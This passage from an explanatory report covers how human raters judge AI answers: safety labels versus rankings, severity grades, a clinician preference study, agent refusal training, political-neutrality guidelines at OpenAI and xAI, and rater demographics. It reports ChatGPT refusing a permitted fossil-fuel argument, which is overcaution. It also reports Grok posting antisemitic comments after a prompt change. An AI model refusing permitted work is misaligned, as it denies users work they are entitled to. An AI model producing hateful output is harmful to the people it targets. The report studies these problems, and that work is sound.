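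If labels draw the line between safe and unsafe, a developer might hope to skip the harmlessness ranking. Ji and colleagues tested this with BeaverTails by replacing the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, much as DeepMind had used separate rules for Sparrow. They also trained a model on a single overall ranking. GPT-4, OpenAI's model, then compared each result with the original Alpaca-7B:

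| Judgments used in training | Won on helpfulness | Won on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings and safety labels | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Helpfulness ranking and harm classifiers (highest probability) | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Helpfulness ranking and harm classifiers (average probability) | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| One overall ranking | 65.07% | 68.64% |

Measuring harm with classifiers alone worked worse than using the harmlessness ranking and labels together, and it did worse on harmlessness than even the single overall ranking. One reason may be that categories are a poor measure of severity. An answer that insults someone and reveals their address falls into two categories, but it may do less harm than a bomb recipe that falls into one. With a ranking, raters can directly indicate which answer is more harmful.

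The experiment fits Meta's results. Most of Meta's pairs had the same label on both answers, so for those pairs the labels don't show which answer is better. But the experiment used 14 separate classifiers, and a single safe-or-unsafe classifier or a graded scale might not do as badly.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the newest of the three Peking projects, contains labels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, covering 19 categories of harm, and 166,800 comparisons. A team of 28 raters worked with AI assistance. Unlike the two earlier projects, the dataset also grades the harm in unsafe answers as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm needs no outside help, moderate harm requires the government or professionals to step in, and severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response.

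These grades would help in the worried parent example. The privacy category includes illegal surveillance, so a rater might label answer A unsafe but grade its harm as minor. That is more informative than giving it the same label as a plan for a terrorist attack. The boundary is still difficult, however. A classifier trained on the labels told safe answers from unsafe ones with 93% accuracy, but it recognized only 47% of the cases at the lowest level of harm, compared with 85% at the middle level.

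The researchers also collected separate and overall rankings for the same answers. They used them to train three versions of Alpaca, and compared each trained model with its original:

| Model | Helpfulness wins, separate / overall | Harmlessness wins, separate / overall |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 87.3% / 81.4% | 86.5% / 86.1% |
| Alpaca2 | 87.4% / 84.3% | 94.0% / 88.6% |
| Alpaca3 | 87.8% / 82.5% | 92.5% / 86.8% |

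Models trained on separate judgments did better every time, although for Alpaca1 the difference in harmlessness was negligible. These models were also trained with the adjustable limit on harm, while the others used ordinary RLHF, so some of the improvement could come from the limit.

In another test, raters graded the safety of individual answers, and Ji and colleagues compared these grades with the PKU-SafeRLHF cost model's scores. A cost of 0 fell between grades 3 and 4, where the researchers had placed the boundary between unsafe and safe. The labels had evidently given zero a stable meaning for these raters. This does not show that the boundary was in the right place, since the same team had defined it.

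### When doctors preferred the less safe model

A recent medical study provides evidence for asking about safety separately. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. In each comparison, a clinician chose the better of two answers to a medical question without knowing which models had written them. The clinicians also scored each answer from −2 to 2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 meant a clinically meaningful failure, such as misleading or unsafe content.

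The models that clinicians preferred were not reliably the safer ones:

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

GPT-OSS had both the highest preference score and the highest rate of harmlessness failures of the 12 models listed. Across all 12, the correlation between the two is about −0.06, or practically none. The paper's plot gives −0.61, which does not match the listed figures.

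Comparing the models requires some caution because clinicians did not judge them all on the same cases. Some models, including GPT-4o, also had to interpret electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), which were much harder than most of the written questions.

Elhassan and colleagues therefore also looked at individual choices. Features such as length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than their own scores for accuracy and harmlessness did. The researchers called these surface features, although completeness can also affect safety, for instance when an answer leaves out a symptom that requires emergency care.

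Clinicians found a meaningful failure of harmlessness or accuracy in 89.9% of the electrocardiogram answers, but in almost none of the general surgery answers. A ranking based on comparisons alone could look just as normal for electrocardiograms as for surgery, because comparisons have no zero point that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

This is strong evidence against using overall preference to measure safety. It is weaker evidence against harmlessness comparisons, because the clinicians judged which answer was better overall, not which was less harmful. Asking about harm directly might have removed much of the conflict, but comparisons still would not have revealed that nearly nine in ten answers about electrocardiograms failed.

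The researchers proposed a correction that goes further than Meta's exclusion rule. If a clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers reversed the preference before ranking the models. This makes sense if the clinician was just impressed by a fluent answer. But the clinician may have accepted a small risk because the answer was much more useful to the patient, and the correction would then count their vote for the answer they had rejected.

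### When a safety label is too coarse to train on

Research on AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as files and payment systems, supports the opposite preference. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) used a method called MOSAIC to train agents to check whether an action was safe before taking it or refusing. Another language model judged the agents' behavior, so the study is evidence about the format of the judgments, not about human raters.

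The agent made four attempts at each task, and the training algorithm rewarded each attempt according to how much better it was than the group's average. When the judge labeled each attempt only "appropriate" or "inappropriate", all four often got the same label, so none was better than average and the agent learned nothing from the safety judgment.

This problem gets worse as an agent improves. If 90% of its attempts are appropriate and the attempts are independent, all four will get the same label about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴). Two appropriate attempts can still differ in important ways. In one, the agent might check a bank account number before sending money, while in the other it might guess the number correctly.

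The researchers therefore had the judge compare all six pairs of attempts. An attempt earned 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie, so its total ranged from 0 to 3. They also argued that comparisons don't require a written standard that covers very different tasks and tools. In their tests, training on comparisons did better than training on the two-way label on most measures of safety. With MOSAIC, one small model's score for completing harmful tasks fell from 0.18 to 0.09.

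Agarwal and colleagues tested only a very coarse label. Severity grades like those in PKU-SafeRLHF would produce fewer identical scores, but the judge would need a standard for assigning the grades.

Pairwise comparisons rank attempts without measuring whether any of them is safe. Comparing four attempts in pairs takes six comparisons, each worth one point, so the average attempt earns 1.5 points whether all four are excellent or all four are dangerous. If every attempt sends a customer's money to a scammer, the one that sends the least may still earn 3 points, and training will make that behavior more likely. A developer could use a safety label to withhold the reward from all four attempts, and use comparisons to rank attempts when at least some are safe.

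## What raters are told about politics and other contested subjects

An answer about abortion or affirmative action can be safe and still take a side. A rater comparing two such answers may choose the one they agree with, and a reward model trained on thousands of these choices could learn the raters' politics as well as their taste in writing. Some developers have therefore given raters separate instructions for contested subjects. OpenAI published part of its instructions in February 2023, while conservative commentators were accusing ChatGPT of favoring the left.

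### OpenAI's 2023 rules for "culture war" topics

OpenAI called the excerpt *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*. It was dated July 2022, but *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) reports that OpenAI had updated it that December, shortly after ChatGPT's launch. One part covered "culture war" topics and named abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. It also included "cultural conflicts based on values, morality, and lifestyle", which is broad enough to cover a parent's question about whether it is wrong to read a daughter's messages.

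The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reprinted OpenAI's main instructions. On a controversial topic, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to offer to describe some viewpoints of people and movements, and to break loaded questions into simpler informational ones where possible. It did not want ChatGPT to affiliate with one side, such as a political party, or judge one group as good or bad.

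Suppose a user asks whether abortion is murder. An answer that follows these rules might explain how the law treats abortion and how a fetus develops, then describe what people on each side believe about the fetus's moral status. A rater should prefer this to a plain yes or no, even if the rater thinks one of those answers is obviously right.

OpenAI was more permissive when users asked for one side of an argument. ChatGPT should generally write it unless the request was "inflammatory or dangerous". If a user wanted an argument for using more fossil fuels, ChatGPT should provide it "without qualifiers". A rater worried about the climate would therefore have to mark down an answer that made the case and then added a paragraph about rising seas.

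The exception covered ideas, actions or crimes that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery and terrorist attacks. ChatGPT should not argue for these in its own voice, but it could describe the arguments that historical people and movements made.

These rules were hard for raters to apply in some cases. Read literally, the ban on judging groups would stop ChatGPT from calling the Ku Klux Klan bad, which OpenAI presumably did not intend. The guidelines also prohibited "content attempting to influence the political process". If someone requests an opinion piece in favor of oil drilling a week before a local vote on drilling, one rule requires the rater to reward the piece and another seems to forbid it.

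### Whether a biased answer is a bug

In the post accompanying the excerpt, OpenAI wrote that raters should not favor any political group, and that any biases that still emerged were "bugs, not features". This is a claim about the company's intent, and it can be true even if ChatGPT's answers leaned heavily to one side, because a model can pick up a political slant from its pretraining text, from raters' choices, or from refusals it learned on other subjects.

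The fossil fuel example offers some support for OpenAI. In *ChatGPT and Fossil Fuels*, a Chicago Boyz blogger repeated a request from Alex Epstein, who defends fossil fuels, for ten paragraphs arguing that using more of them would increase human happiness. ChatGPT refused both times, on the grounds that such an argument "goes against scientific consensus and the principles of sustainability". The published guidelines required ChatGPT to fulfill such requests, so the refusal went against company policy, at least by the time OpenAI released them.

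The policy may not have come first. OpenAI revised the guidelines in December 2022 based on what it had learned from the launch, and it introduced the fossil fuel case as something a user had asked for. It may have added the example after people complained. If so, the earlier guidelines did not cover the case, and ChatGPT picked up a political judgment in training that nobody had written down.

Brookings researchers documented another apparent bug in mid-April 2023, when ChatGPT would write a poem about President Biden but not about former President Trump. By early May, it would write both. This kind of bias is easy to recognize because swapping the names should not change whether the assistant helps.

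Many political questions have no such mirror image. Denton, a critic quoted in USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), agreed that no AI software could be politically neutral, but thought OpenAI had "overcorrected" toward the left in trying to avoid offensive output. If complete neutrality is impossible, a company can't identify every bias by measuring how far an answer departs from it. The company's policy first has to define what an unbiased answer about transgender rights, for example, would look like. OpenAI promised to give raters clearer instructions about bias and controversial figures and themes.

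### From avoiding positions to "intellectual freedom"

OpenAI expanded its treatment of these subjects in the February 2025 Model Spec. It said the new version embraced intellectual freedom, which it defined as the idea that AI should help people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions", however controversial the topic. The Spec no longer lists raters among its readers, but it still shows which answers their guidelines should favor.

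The 2023 guidelines had already allowed ChatGPT to discuss controversial topics. In the new Spec, OpenAI (2025) also treated avoidance as a fault, calling a refusal to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda". In one example, about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, an answer breaks the rules if it changes the subject or if it politely describes the square's monuments but leaves out the killings.

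The assistant should also generally present a perspective from any point on a spectrum of opinion if a user asks for it. OpenAI's examples include an argument for limiting city buildings to three stories, a defense of taxes addressed to someone who dislikes them, and a critique of OpenAI itself. The objective stance is a default that users and businesses building products on OpenAI's models can override. If a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the correct reply to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" begins with "No".

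The developer has to show raters the business's instruction as well as the user's question and the two answers, because raters should mark down a reply that takes a side unless the business told the model to take that side. As OpenAI acknowledged, the user may not see the instruction either, and could mistake a viewpoint the business requested for the model's default answer.

OpenAI also set limits on neutrality. The assistant should answer plainly where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". For example, it should say that tall people may of course play sports, and that it would be okay to misgender one person to prevent a nuclear war. Early in 2023, conservative outlets had mocked ChatGPT for claiming that using a racial slur was never morally permissible, even to disarm a nuclear bomb. By 2025, OpenAI had added a very similar dilemma to its rules, with the answer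 those critics wanted.

### Answers that preach

An assistant can lecture the user without endorsing a party. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a user asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day. The approved answer says "Absolutely!" and mentions history, family and friends. The rejected answer allows the celebration but recommends a "critical, inclusive mindset" and supporting causes that promote equity. OpenAI faulted the rejected answer for implying that there was a correct way to celebrate and for its "heavy-handed emphasis on critical reflection and activism". Leaked instructions from Google and Meta projects in 2025 also dealt with "preachy" answers.

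Raters may find preaching harder to judge than a refusal, because people tend not to notice preaching they agree with. They might disagree, for example, about whether the rejected answer about Independence Day is thoughtful or insufferable. A more concrete instruction could help, such as to check whether the answer contains moral advice the user did not request. But even that would need exceptions. If the worried parent asks only which monitoring app is cheapest, answer B's suggestion to talk to the girl is unrequested moral advice, but OpenAI and Meta have both given raters reasons to reward it.

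OpenAI's examples also treat moral caveats differently. In the Independence Day example, a reminder of the country's treatment of marginalized people counts against the answer. When a user wants an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved answer begins by saying that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. The difference is defensible, since the first user wanted reassurance about a holiday and the second wanted praise for a dictator. But it depends on which historical wrongs an answer should mention, and people with different politics will judge that differently.

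### One request under both sets of rules

The Stalin request shows how a change in policy can reverse a rater's choice. Suppose the model gives three answers:

| Answer | Under the 2023 guidelines | Under the February 2025 Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for Stalin's leadership, citing industrialization, and notes the millions of deaths | Breaks the ban on arguing for mass killing, if the rater thinks the ban applies | OpenAI's example of a correct answer |
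| Reports what Stalin's admirers have argued, without adopting their case | Preferred | Probably acceptable, but it doesn't fully do what the user asked |
| Declines and offers another topic | Safe, but withholds a description that the rules allow | OpenAI's example of a violation |

In 2023, a rater comparing the first two answers should probably have chosen the second, because the guidelines allowed ChatGPT to describe the arguments of historical movements but not to make them in its own voice. By 2025, the rater should have chosen the first, because the user had asked for an argument and OpenAI wanted the model to give one.

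The older rules leave the first answer open to interpretation. A rater could argue that praising Soviet factories isn't the same as promoting the purges, so the ban doesn't apply. The 2025 example removes most of this discretion because it includes the actual request.

The rules in both years favor writing the fossil fuel argument. The change therefore matters more for views that most people find repugnant than for ordinary party politics, where OpenAI already wanted ChatGPT to comply.

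### Later revisions

OpenAI has kept the general approach while revising the details. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how OpenAI's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for a question such as "Why are scientists hiding the fact that global warming is natural?", which an assistant can't answer properly without rejecting part of it.

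The October 2026 revision kept objectivity as a strong default. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly request a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing at a user's preferences. A user who mentions going to church should get the same answer about abortion as one who mentions a protest march, unless either asks for a particular viewpoint. Mowshowitz judged the whole revision "philosophically and practically similar" to the previous Spec.

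### What xAI told its tutors about "woke" answers

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, calls its raters tutors. According to Musk Watch, Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI had told them to be wary of "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* also cites Business Insider as reporting that xAI told tutors to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. In its documents, xAI also warned tutors against "social phobias", including racism, antisemitism and Islamophobia.

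OpenAI's published rule against taking sides applies equally to the left and the right, while xAI's reported instructions single out one side's errors. Musk has said that he wants "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not", and he thinks other companies' assistants are biased to the left. If he is right about that bias, singling it out may be reasonable.

A developer that tells tutors to look for only one kind of bias also needs to measure the other kind regularly, or it won't know when to stop. Suppose that 180 of 1,000 answers lean left and 20 lean right, and that tutors catch 80% of the biased answers they look for. If they look for both kinds, 36 left-leaning and 4 right-leaning answers remain. There are far fewer biased answers, but the ratio is still nine to one. If they look only for left-leaning answers, 36 and 20 remain, which is closer to balance. But if the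 model had started with 100 of each, the same one-sided search would leave 20 left-leaning answers and 100 right-leaning ones.

The public evidence doesn't show what effect the tutors' instructions had. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to different versions of Grok. According to its findings, quoted in FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right by July 11, 2025, especially on government and the economy. The answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. If xAI wanted its tutors to make Grok less progressive on social issues, the results were partly the opposite of what it intended.

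These tests covered all of xAI's changes together, including some that did not involve tutors. Around July 4, the company added a line to Grok's standing instructions, the text that a chatbot receives with every conversation, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek (2025) reported that Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. A developer can change such text in minutes and affect every answer, whereas tutors' judgments influence a model only after more training. The episode is therefore poor evidence about rater guidelines, but it shows that a model can take a vague instruction to resist political correctness much further than its developer wanted.

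### Federal contracts and "ideological neutrality"

Companies also have a commercial reason to define political bias. In July 2025, the Trump administration issued an executive order that bars "woke" AI from federal contracts and requires AI systems the government buys to meet standards of "ideological neutrality" and "truth-seeking". In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on how agencies should apply these standards when they buy language models.

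An order about purchasing could affect how raters choose between answers, even if it contains no instructions for them. A company that has to show a customer that its model is neutral needs some standard of neutrality, and it can apply that standard in its rater guidelines, among other places. The company might also prefer to train one model for everybody instead of a separate one for the government, in which case the government's standard could affect the answers the public gets.

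The two requirements can also conflict. An agency employee might ask whether humans are causing climate change. The truthful answer is yes, though some people will consider it ideological. If a rater puts neutrality first and prefers an answer that treats the question as open, the assistant becomes less truthful. The word "woke" raises the same difficulty as xAI's instructions, because it refers to a fault of one political side. In this case, the customer that decides what counts as neutral is also a political actor.

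### The case for not taking sides

Defenders of neutrality point out that many different people use the same assistant. A newspaper can support a party because readers know its politics and can buy another paper. An assistant answers privately, in a helpful tone, and a slight political bias across millions of conversations could influence public opinion without anyone noticing. In 2023, OpenAI linked its plans for customization and public input to its commitment to avoid "undue concentration of power".

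OpenAI also argued, in its March 2026 post on the Spec, that the alternative would give the company far too large a role, because it would be ruling on moral questions very broadly. This is a strong argument for questions such as whether abortion is wrong, since neither OpenAI's staff nor the raters they hire have special expertise that would justify settling the matter for everybody.

Judging answers on neutrality also makes it easier for raters to agree. Two raters who disagree about whether abortion is moral can still agree that an answer leaves out one side's main argument.

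### Who decides what is contested

Critics reply that someone must decide which questions are contested and which are settled before these rules can apply. In 2023, The Verge gave the example of climate change, which scientists agree humans are causing but many right-wing outlets call part of a natural cycle. The Verge asked whether ChatGPT should present the natural-cycle view because a vocal group believes it, and whether OpenAI should be the one to separate "misinformation" from "controversial statements".

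TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* raised a related objection to the 2025 Spec. OpenAI wanted its models to supply important context without taking sides, and the article called it "either naive or disingenuous" to imply that supplying context could be separated from taking sides. Even a list of accurate facts can favor one side, depending on which facts are included.

Defenders have three main replies. One is that guidelines can separate facts from values. OpenAI's 2023 guidelines, for example, recommended breaking loaded questions into informational ones. The assistant can then state the evidence plainly and leave the moral choice to the user.

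Another approach is to ask the public, as OpenAI did in its survey. This makes the decision less dependent on the company's staff. But broad agreement among 1,000 people can hide a minority that disagrees strongly, and on contested subjects that minority may be one side of the dispute. OpenAI also chose which disagreements to act on. Joanne Jang, who worked on model behavior at OpenAI, told The Verge that no single set of standards would please everyone in the world.

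Stray (2025) gives the most precise reply in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. He rejects "objectivity" as too incoherent to be useful, and points out that an answer can deceive people even if every fact in it is true. He instead proposes "maximum equal approval", which means that the same percentage of people on each side should approve of an answer, and that this percentage should be as high as possible. People approve of an answer if they say it fairly includes their perspective, even if they disagree with it.

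A developer could test whether an answer is even-handed by recruiting raters from both sides of an issue, recording which side each rater is on, and asking them whether the answer represents their view fairly. Ordinary comparisons don't provide this information because they don't record which side a rater is on.

### Testing the replies on oil drilling

Suppose a user asks, "Should my country stop drilling for new oil?" The question combines a scientific issue, the cause of global warming, with a political one about how to weigh future damage against jobs and energy prices today. The percentages below are invented, but they show how Stray's test would work:

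| Answer | Approval from supporters of a ban | Approval from opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Human-caused warming is settled; arguments for a ban only | 90% | 20% |
| The cause of warming is open; arguments on both sides | 50% | 50% |
| Human-caused warming is settled; arguments on both sides | 70% | 70% |

The third answer would do best on Stray's test because both sides approve of it equally, and more than they approve of the second. It also fits OpenAI's method of separating facts from values. The defenders' replies work well in this case because the assistant can be truthful about the science without telling the user how to vote.

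But if opponents of a ban cared more about the cause of warming, only 40% of them might approve of the third answer. The second would then be the only one with equal approval, although it gets the science wrong. To reject it, a developer would have to decide in advance that answers may not treat human-caused warming as an open question. Critics are talking about that decision, and a developer can't use Stray's test to make it.

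Despite the critics' argument, some of these rulings are more partisan than others. A developer can justify this one with evidence that people of any party can examine, and can publish the ruling so that they can object. It can also apply the same standard to errors on the other side, for example by marking down an answer that exaggerates what scientists expect from warming. A rule that raters should look only for climate denial, or only for climate alarmism, would hold only one side to that standard.

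The worried parent's case is harder because no scientific finding can settle it. If the parent asks whether it is wrong to read a sixteen-year-old's messages, the rules on contested subjects favor an answer that describes several views. If the parent asks for an argument in favor of it, the assistant should generally write one. But if the parent asks how to hide a monitoring app, a privacy rule may require the assistant to refuse.

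The company has then treated the same moral question as open when people discuss it and settled when they want to act on it. Its best defense is that the app can harm the daughter, who hasn't agreed to it, while an argument doesn't give anyone access to her messages. That is a good reason to treat the requests differently, but it is also a moral position about what parents owe their children.

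## Who the raters are and whether their makeup shows in the models

Even detailed rules about contested subjects leave some choices to raters, so it may matter who the raters are. Parents of teenagers might judge the worried parent's request differently from 20-year-olds who remember hiding their phones. Several developers published surveys of their raters in 2022. Researchers have since compared the opinions models express with those of different groups of people, but the raters' backgrounds are only one of many possible explanations for the results.

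### What developers have disclosed

Three of the projects described so far published fairly detailed figures. Anthropic surveyed its general pool of raters separately from its select raters:

| Raters | Survey answers | Country or nationality | White | College degree or higher | Under 35 | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 19 of about 40 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, the rest from seven other countries | 31.6% | 89% | 74% | Politics, religion, income, disability, sexual orientation |
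| Anthropic, general | 115 of 324 | United States | 81.7% | 64% | 25% | Politics, religion, income |
| Anthropic, select | 28 of about 30 | United States for those from Mechanical Turk | 67.9% | 71% | 46% | Politics, religion, income |
| Sparrow | Number not given | United Kingdom | 81% | 100% | 48% | Politics, religion, disability |

InstructGPT's raters look the most international, but only 19 answered the survey, so each person accounts for about five percentage points. The survey's list of ethnicities had no entry for South Asians, although more than a quarter of the respondents were Bangladeshi or Indian. Some of them presumably chose "Southeast Asian", which would help explain why that group makes up 52.6% of respondents.

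Ganguli and colleagues compared Anthropic's general raters with census figures. The raters were slightly more likely to be white than the US population, but about twice as likely to have a college degree. One of the 115 identified as Hispanic.

Some of these figures follow from hiring rules. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, DeepMind accepted only UK residents who spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree for tasks such as judging whether Sparrow had insulted someone. Anthropic tried Mechanical Turk workers from other countries, but Bai and colleagues thought the quality of the data was considerably lower. They relied on spot checks rather than a systematic study, so they may have mistaken some unfamiliar ways of writing for poor work. For legal reasons, OpenAI could not select InstructGPT's raters by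 demographic group, so it asked candidates which groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech for.

Google's LaMDA used 116 safety raters. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that these raters might not fully reflect the model's users, and that too many were between 25 and 34. A later red-teaming project, *STAR* (2024), also used only American raters, but they were more varied, with 55.3% identifying as white, 24.3% as Black and 12.8% as Hispanic. *STAR* also reported its raters' religion, which the surveys in the table left out.

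### What a survey of raters can't show

Anthropic's survey was anonymous, so nobody can connect a rater's age or ethnicity to a particular label. For the same reason, Ganguli and colleagues could not examine whether raters' backgrounds affected their attacks.

The survey also counts each person once, although about 50 of the 324 raters made some 80% of the attacks. Only 115 raters answered it. If they included all 50 of the busiest raters, the respondents made roughly 85% of the attacks. If they included none of them, the respondents made about 8%. The published percentages could be the same in both cases.

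A developer could fix this by weighting each rater's survey answers by the number of comparisons they made. But about 20 people produced most of the data for Anthropic's assistant, and the more detailed the figures for such a small group are, the more likely it is that readers could identify some of them.

In its February 2023 post on how ChatGPT should behave, OpenAI wrote that it was working to share aggregated demographic information about its raters while respecting privacy rules, because it considered their makeup "an additional source of potential bias in system outputs". OpenAI set no date and did not specify which traits it would report. An unweighted table would have the same weakness as Anthropic's.

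The surveys in the table also left out traits that probably matter for moral questions. Politics and religion would help predict how someone compares two answers about abortion, but none of the surveys covers either. The results don't show whether raters have children, which could easily matter more than their ethnicity when they compare answers to the worried parent's request.

### How models' opinions changed after feedback training

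One way to look for the raters' influence is to give models an opinion poll. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center and put them to nine models from OpenAI and another developer, AI21 Labs. They measured how likely each model was to choose each answer, then compared these probabilities with the answers of Americans in 60 demographic groups. The similarity score is:

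score = average over all questions of [ 1 − W / (N − 1) ]

N is the number of possible answers. W measures how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the scale of answers to match the group's. Suppose a poll asks how much right parents have to read a teenager's messages, with four options from "a great deal" to "none". The model always picks "a great deal", while half the group picks that and the other half picks the next option down. Matching the group would mean moving half of the model's probability by one step, so W is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. If everyone in the group had picked "none", W would be 3 and the score would be 0.

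The table compares two models that the researchers classed as base models with two that had gone through training on human feedback:

| Model | Feedback training | Very conservative | Conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's davinci | No | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.768 |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | Yes | 0.661 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.711 |
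| AI21's j1-grande | No | 0.805 | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.780 |
| AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta | Yes | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | 0.782 |

Davinci matched very conservative and very liberal Americans about equally well, but text-davinci-003 matched the very liberal group better by 0.05. The AI21 models showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The groups that the feedback-trained models matched best also differed from those of the base models, shifting toward liberal, educated and wealthy people.

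But text-davinci-003 scored lower than davinci for every group, including liberals, so a move to the left explains only part of the change. The newer model had also largely stopped reflecting differences of opinion within a group, for example giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Reinforcement learning tends to exaggerate majority preferences, which could produce this result even if the raters' opinions were varied.

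The raters' demographics fit some of these findings. Most of the raters in the published surveys had degrees, and the models moved toward the opinions of educated people. The demographics fit other findings badly. Only 17% of InstructGPT's respondents were American, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered them, so the group's makeup does not obviously explain the almost unanimous support for Biden.

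Santurkar and colleagues found that every model represented people aged 65 and over poorly, and very few of the surveyed raters were that old. But the base models, which had not learned from raters' choices, also represented this group poorly, so the pretraining text is probably a better explanation. Text-davinci-003 was generally liberal but expressed conservative views on religion.

The poll is a limited measure of how an assistant behaves. The researchers left out refusals when they calculated a model's opinions, so a model could receive a score for a view it would decline to give in conversation. The companies had also described their models incompletely, and two finished models can differ in many ways besides whether raters compared their answers.

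### A similar shift with an AI as the judge

To find out which stage of training causes such changes, researchers need to test the same model before and after each stage. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, did this for four open chat models with available earlier versions. They used 245 questions from international surveys that people in seven countries had answered. Training moved all the models toward American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but there was little change relative to opinion in Australia, Brazil and Germany.

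Of the four models, only Llama 2 Chat had learned from people's comparisons. The developers of the other three, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, had used GPT-4 to judge the answers, so human raters can't have directly caused those models' shift toward American opinion. GPT-4 had itself learned from human feedback, and some of the preferences of OpenAI's raters may have reached these models secondhand. Still, a model can shift toward American opinion without its developer hiring any raters.

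Demonstrations may have a greater effect than comparisons. Ryan and colleagues had models read transcripts of a game in which one player helps another guess a secret word, then guess the word themselves. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The base models scored about equally badly on all three, at 5% or 8% depending on the model family. Training on demonstrations raised one model's accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, but by only 20.3 points for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. The later training on comparisons changed the results much less.

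Developers can cause effects like these by accident. Tülu's developers meant to build an English assistant, but about 13% of its demonstrations were in other languages, and the model became better at answering questions in most of the languages tested. All four chat models became worse at answering questions in Bengali. Just 71 of Tülu's demonstrations were in Bengali, and none of Zephyr's were.

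A biased reward model does not always produce a biased assistant. Starling's reward model gave higher scores to an assistant that claimed to come from an English-speaking Western country than to one that claimed to come from the Middle East or Africa. On 554 questions about countries, collected from Reddit, the reward model rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States. Yet the assistant trained on its scores did not seem to pick up this bias. So even if raters' backgrounds affect a reward model, the assistant has to be tested separately to see whether they affect it too.

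Guidelines and prompts could also shift a model's opinions. A rule against demeaning protected groups might lead both conservative and liberal raters to prefer answers that sound liberal on discrimination. OpenAI's early prompts came disproportionately from people in its own networks, which could also have influenced its models' opinions.

To isolate the effect of the raters, a developer could have two groups with different backgrounds label the same answers under the same guidelines, then train otherwise identical assistants on each set of labels. Neither Santurkar and colleagues nor Ryan and colleagues ran this experiment. Their results show that training changes whose opinions a model expresses, but are weak evidence that raters' demographics caused the change.

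### Whether raters should be representative

Some researchers consider the choice of raters a moral decision, even when a developer simply hires whoever is cheapest or easiest to reach, because it determines whose sense of fairness counts. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) argue that people's social position and life history shape how they judge fairness, so if a developer treats raters as interchangeable and averages their labels, the model will reflect the norms of whichever group is best represented. They cite earlier studies that found systematic differences in how people from different backgrounds label toxic language and political views.

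The opposing view is that raters' backgrounds matter little if the guidelines settle the answer. A rater doesn't need a particular background to check whether a false story has a disclaimer. InstructGPT's reward models also predicted held-out raters' choices fairly well, although all the raters had passed the same screening.

A simple calculation shows when each view is right. Suppose that 40% of raters with teenage children, but 70% of other raters, consider answer A, about hiding the monitoring app, more harmful than answer B. If w is the share of raters who have teenagers, the share of all raters who mark A as more harmful is:

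share = 0.4 × w + 0.7 × (1 − w)

If parents of teenagers make up 10% of the raters, the share preferring answer B is 67%, and the reward model learns to favor that answer. If they make up 80%, the share falls to 46%, and the model learns to favor the app. But if the guidelines prohibit helping with secret monitoring, and 94% of these parents and 96% of the other raters follow the rule, raising the proportion of parents from 10% to 80% lowers the share only from 95.8% to 94.4%. The raters' makeup therefore matters to the extent that groups still disagree after reading the guidelines.

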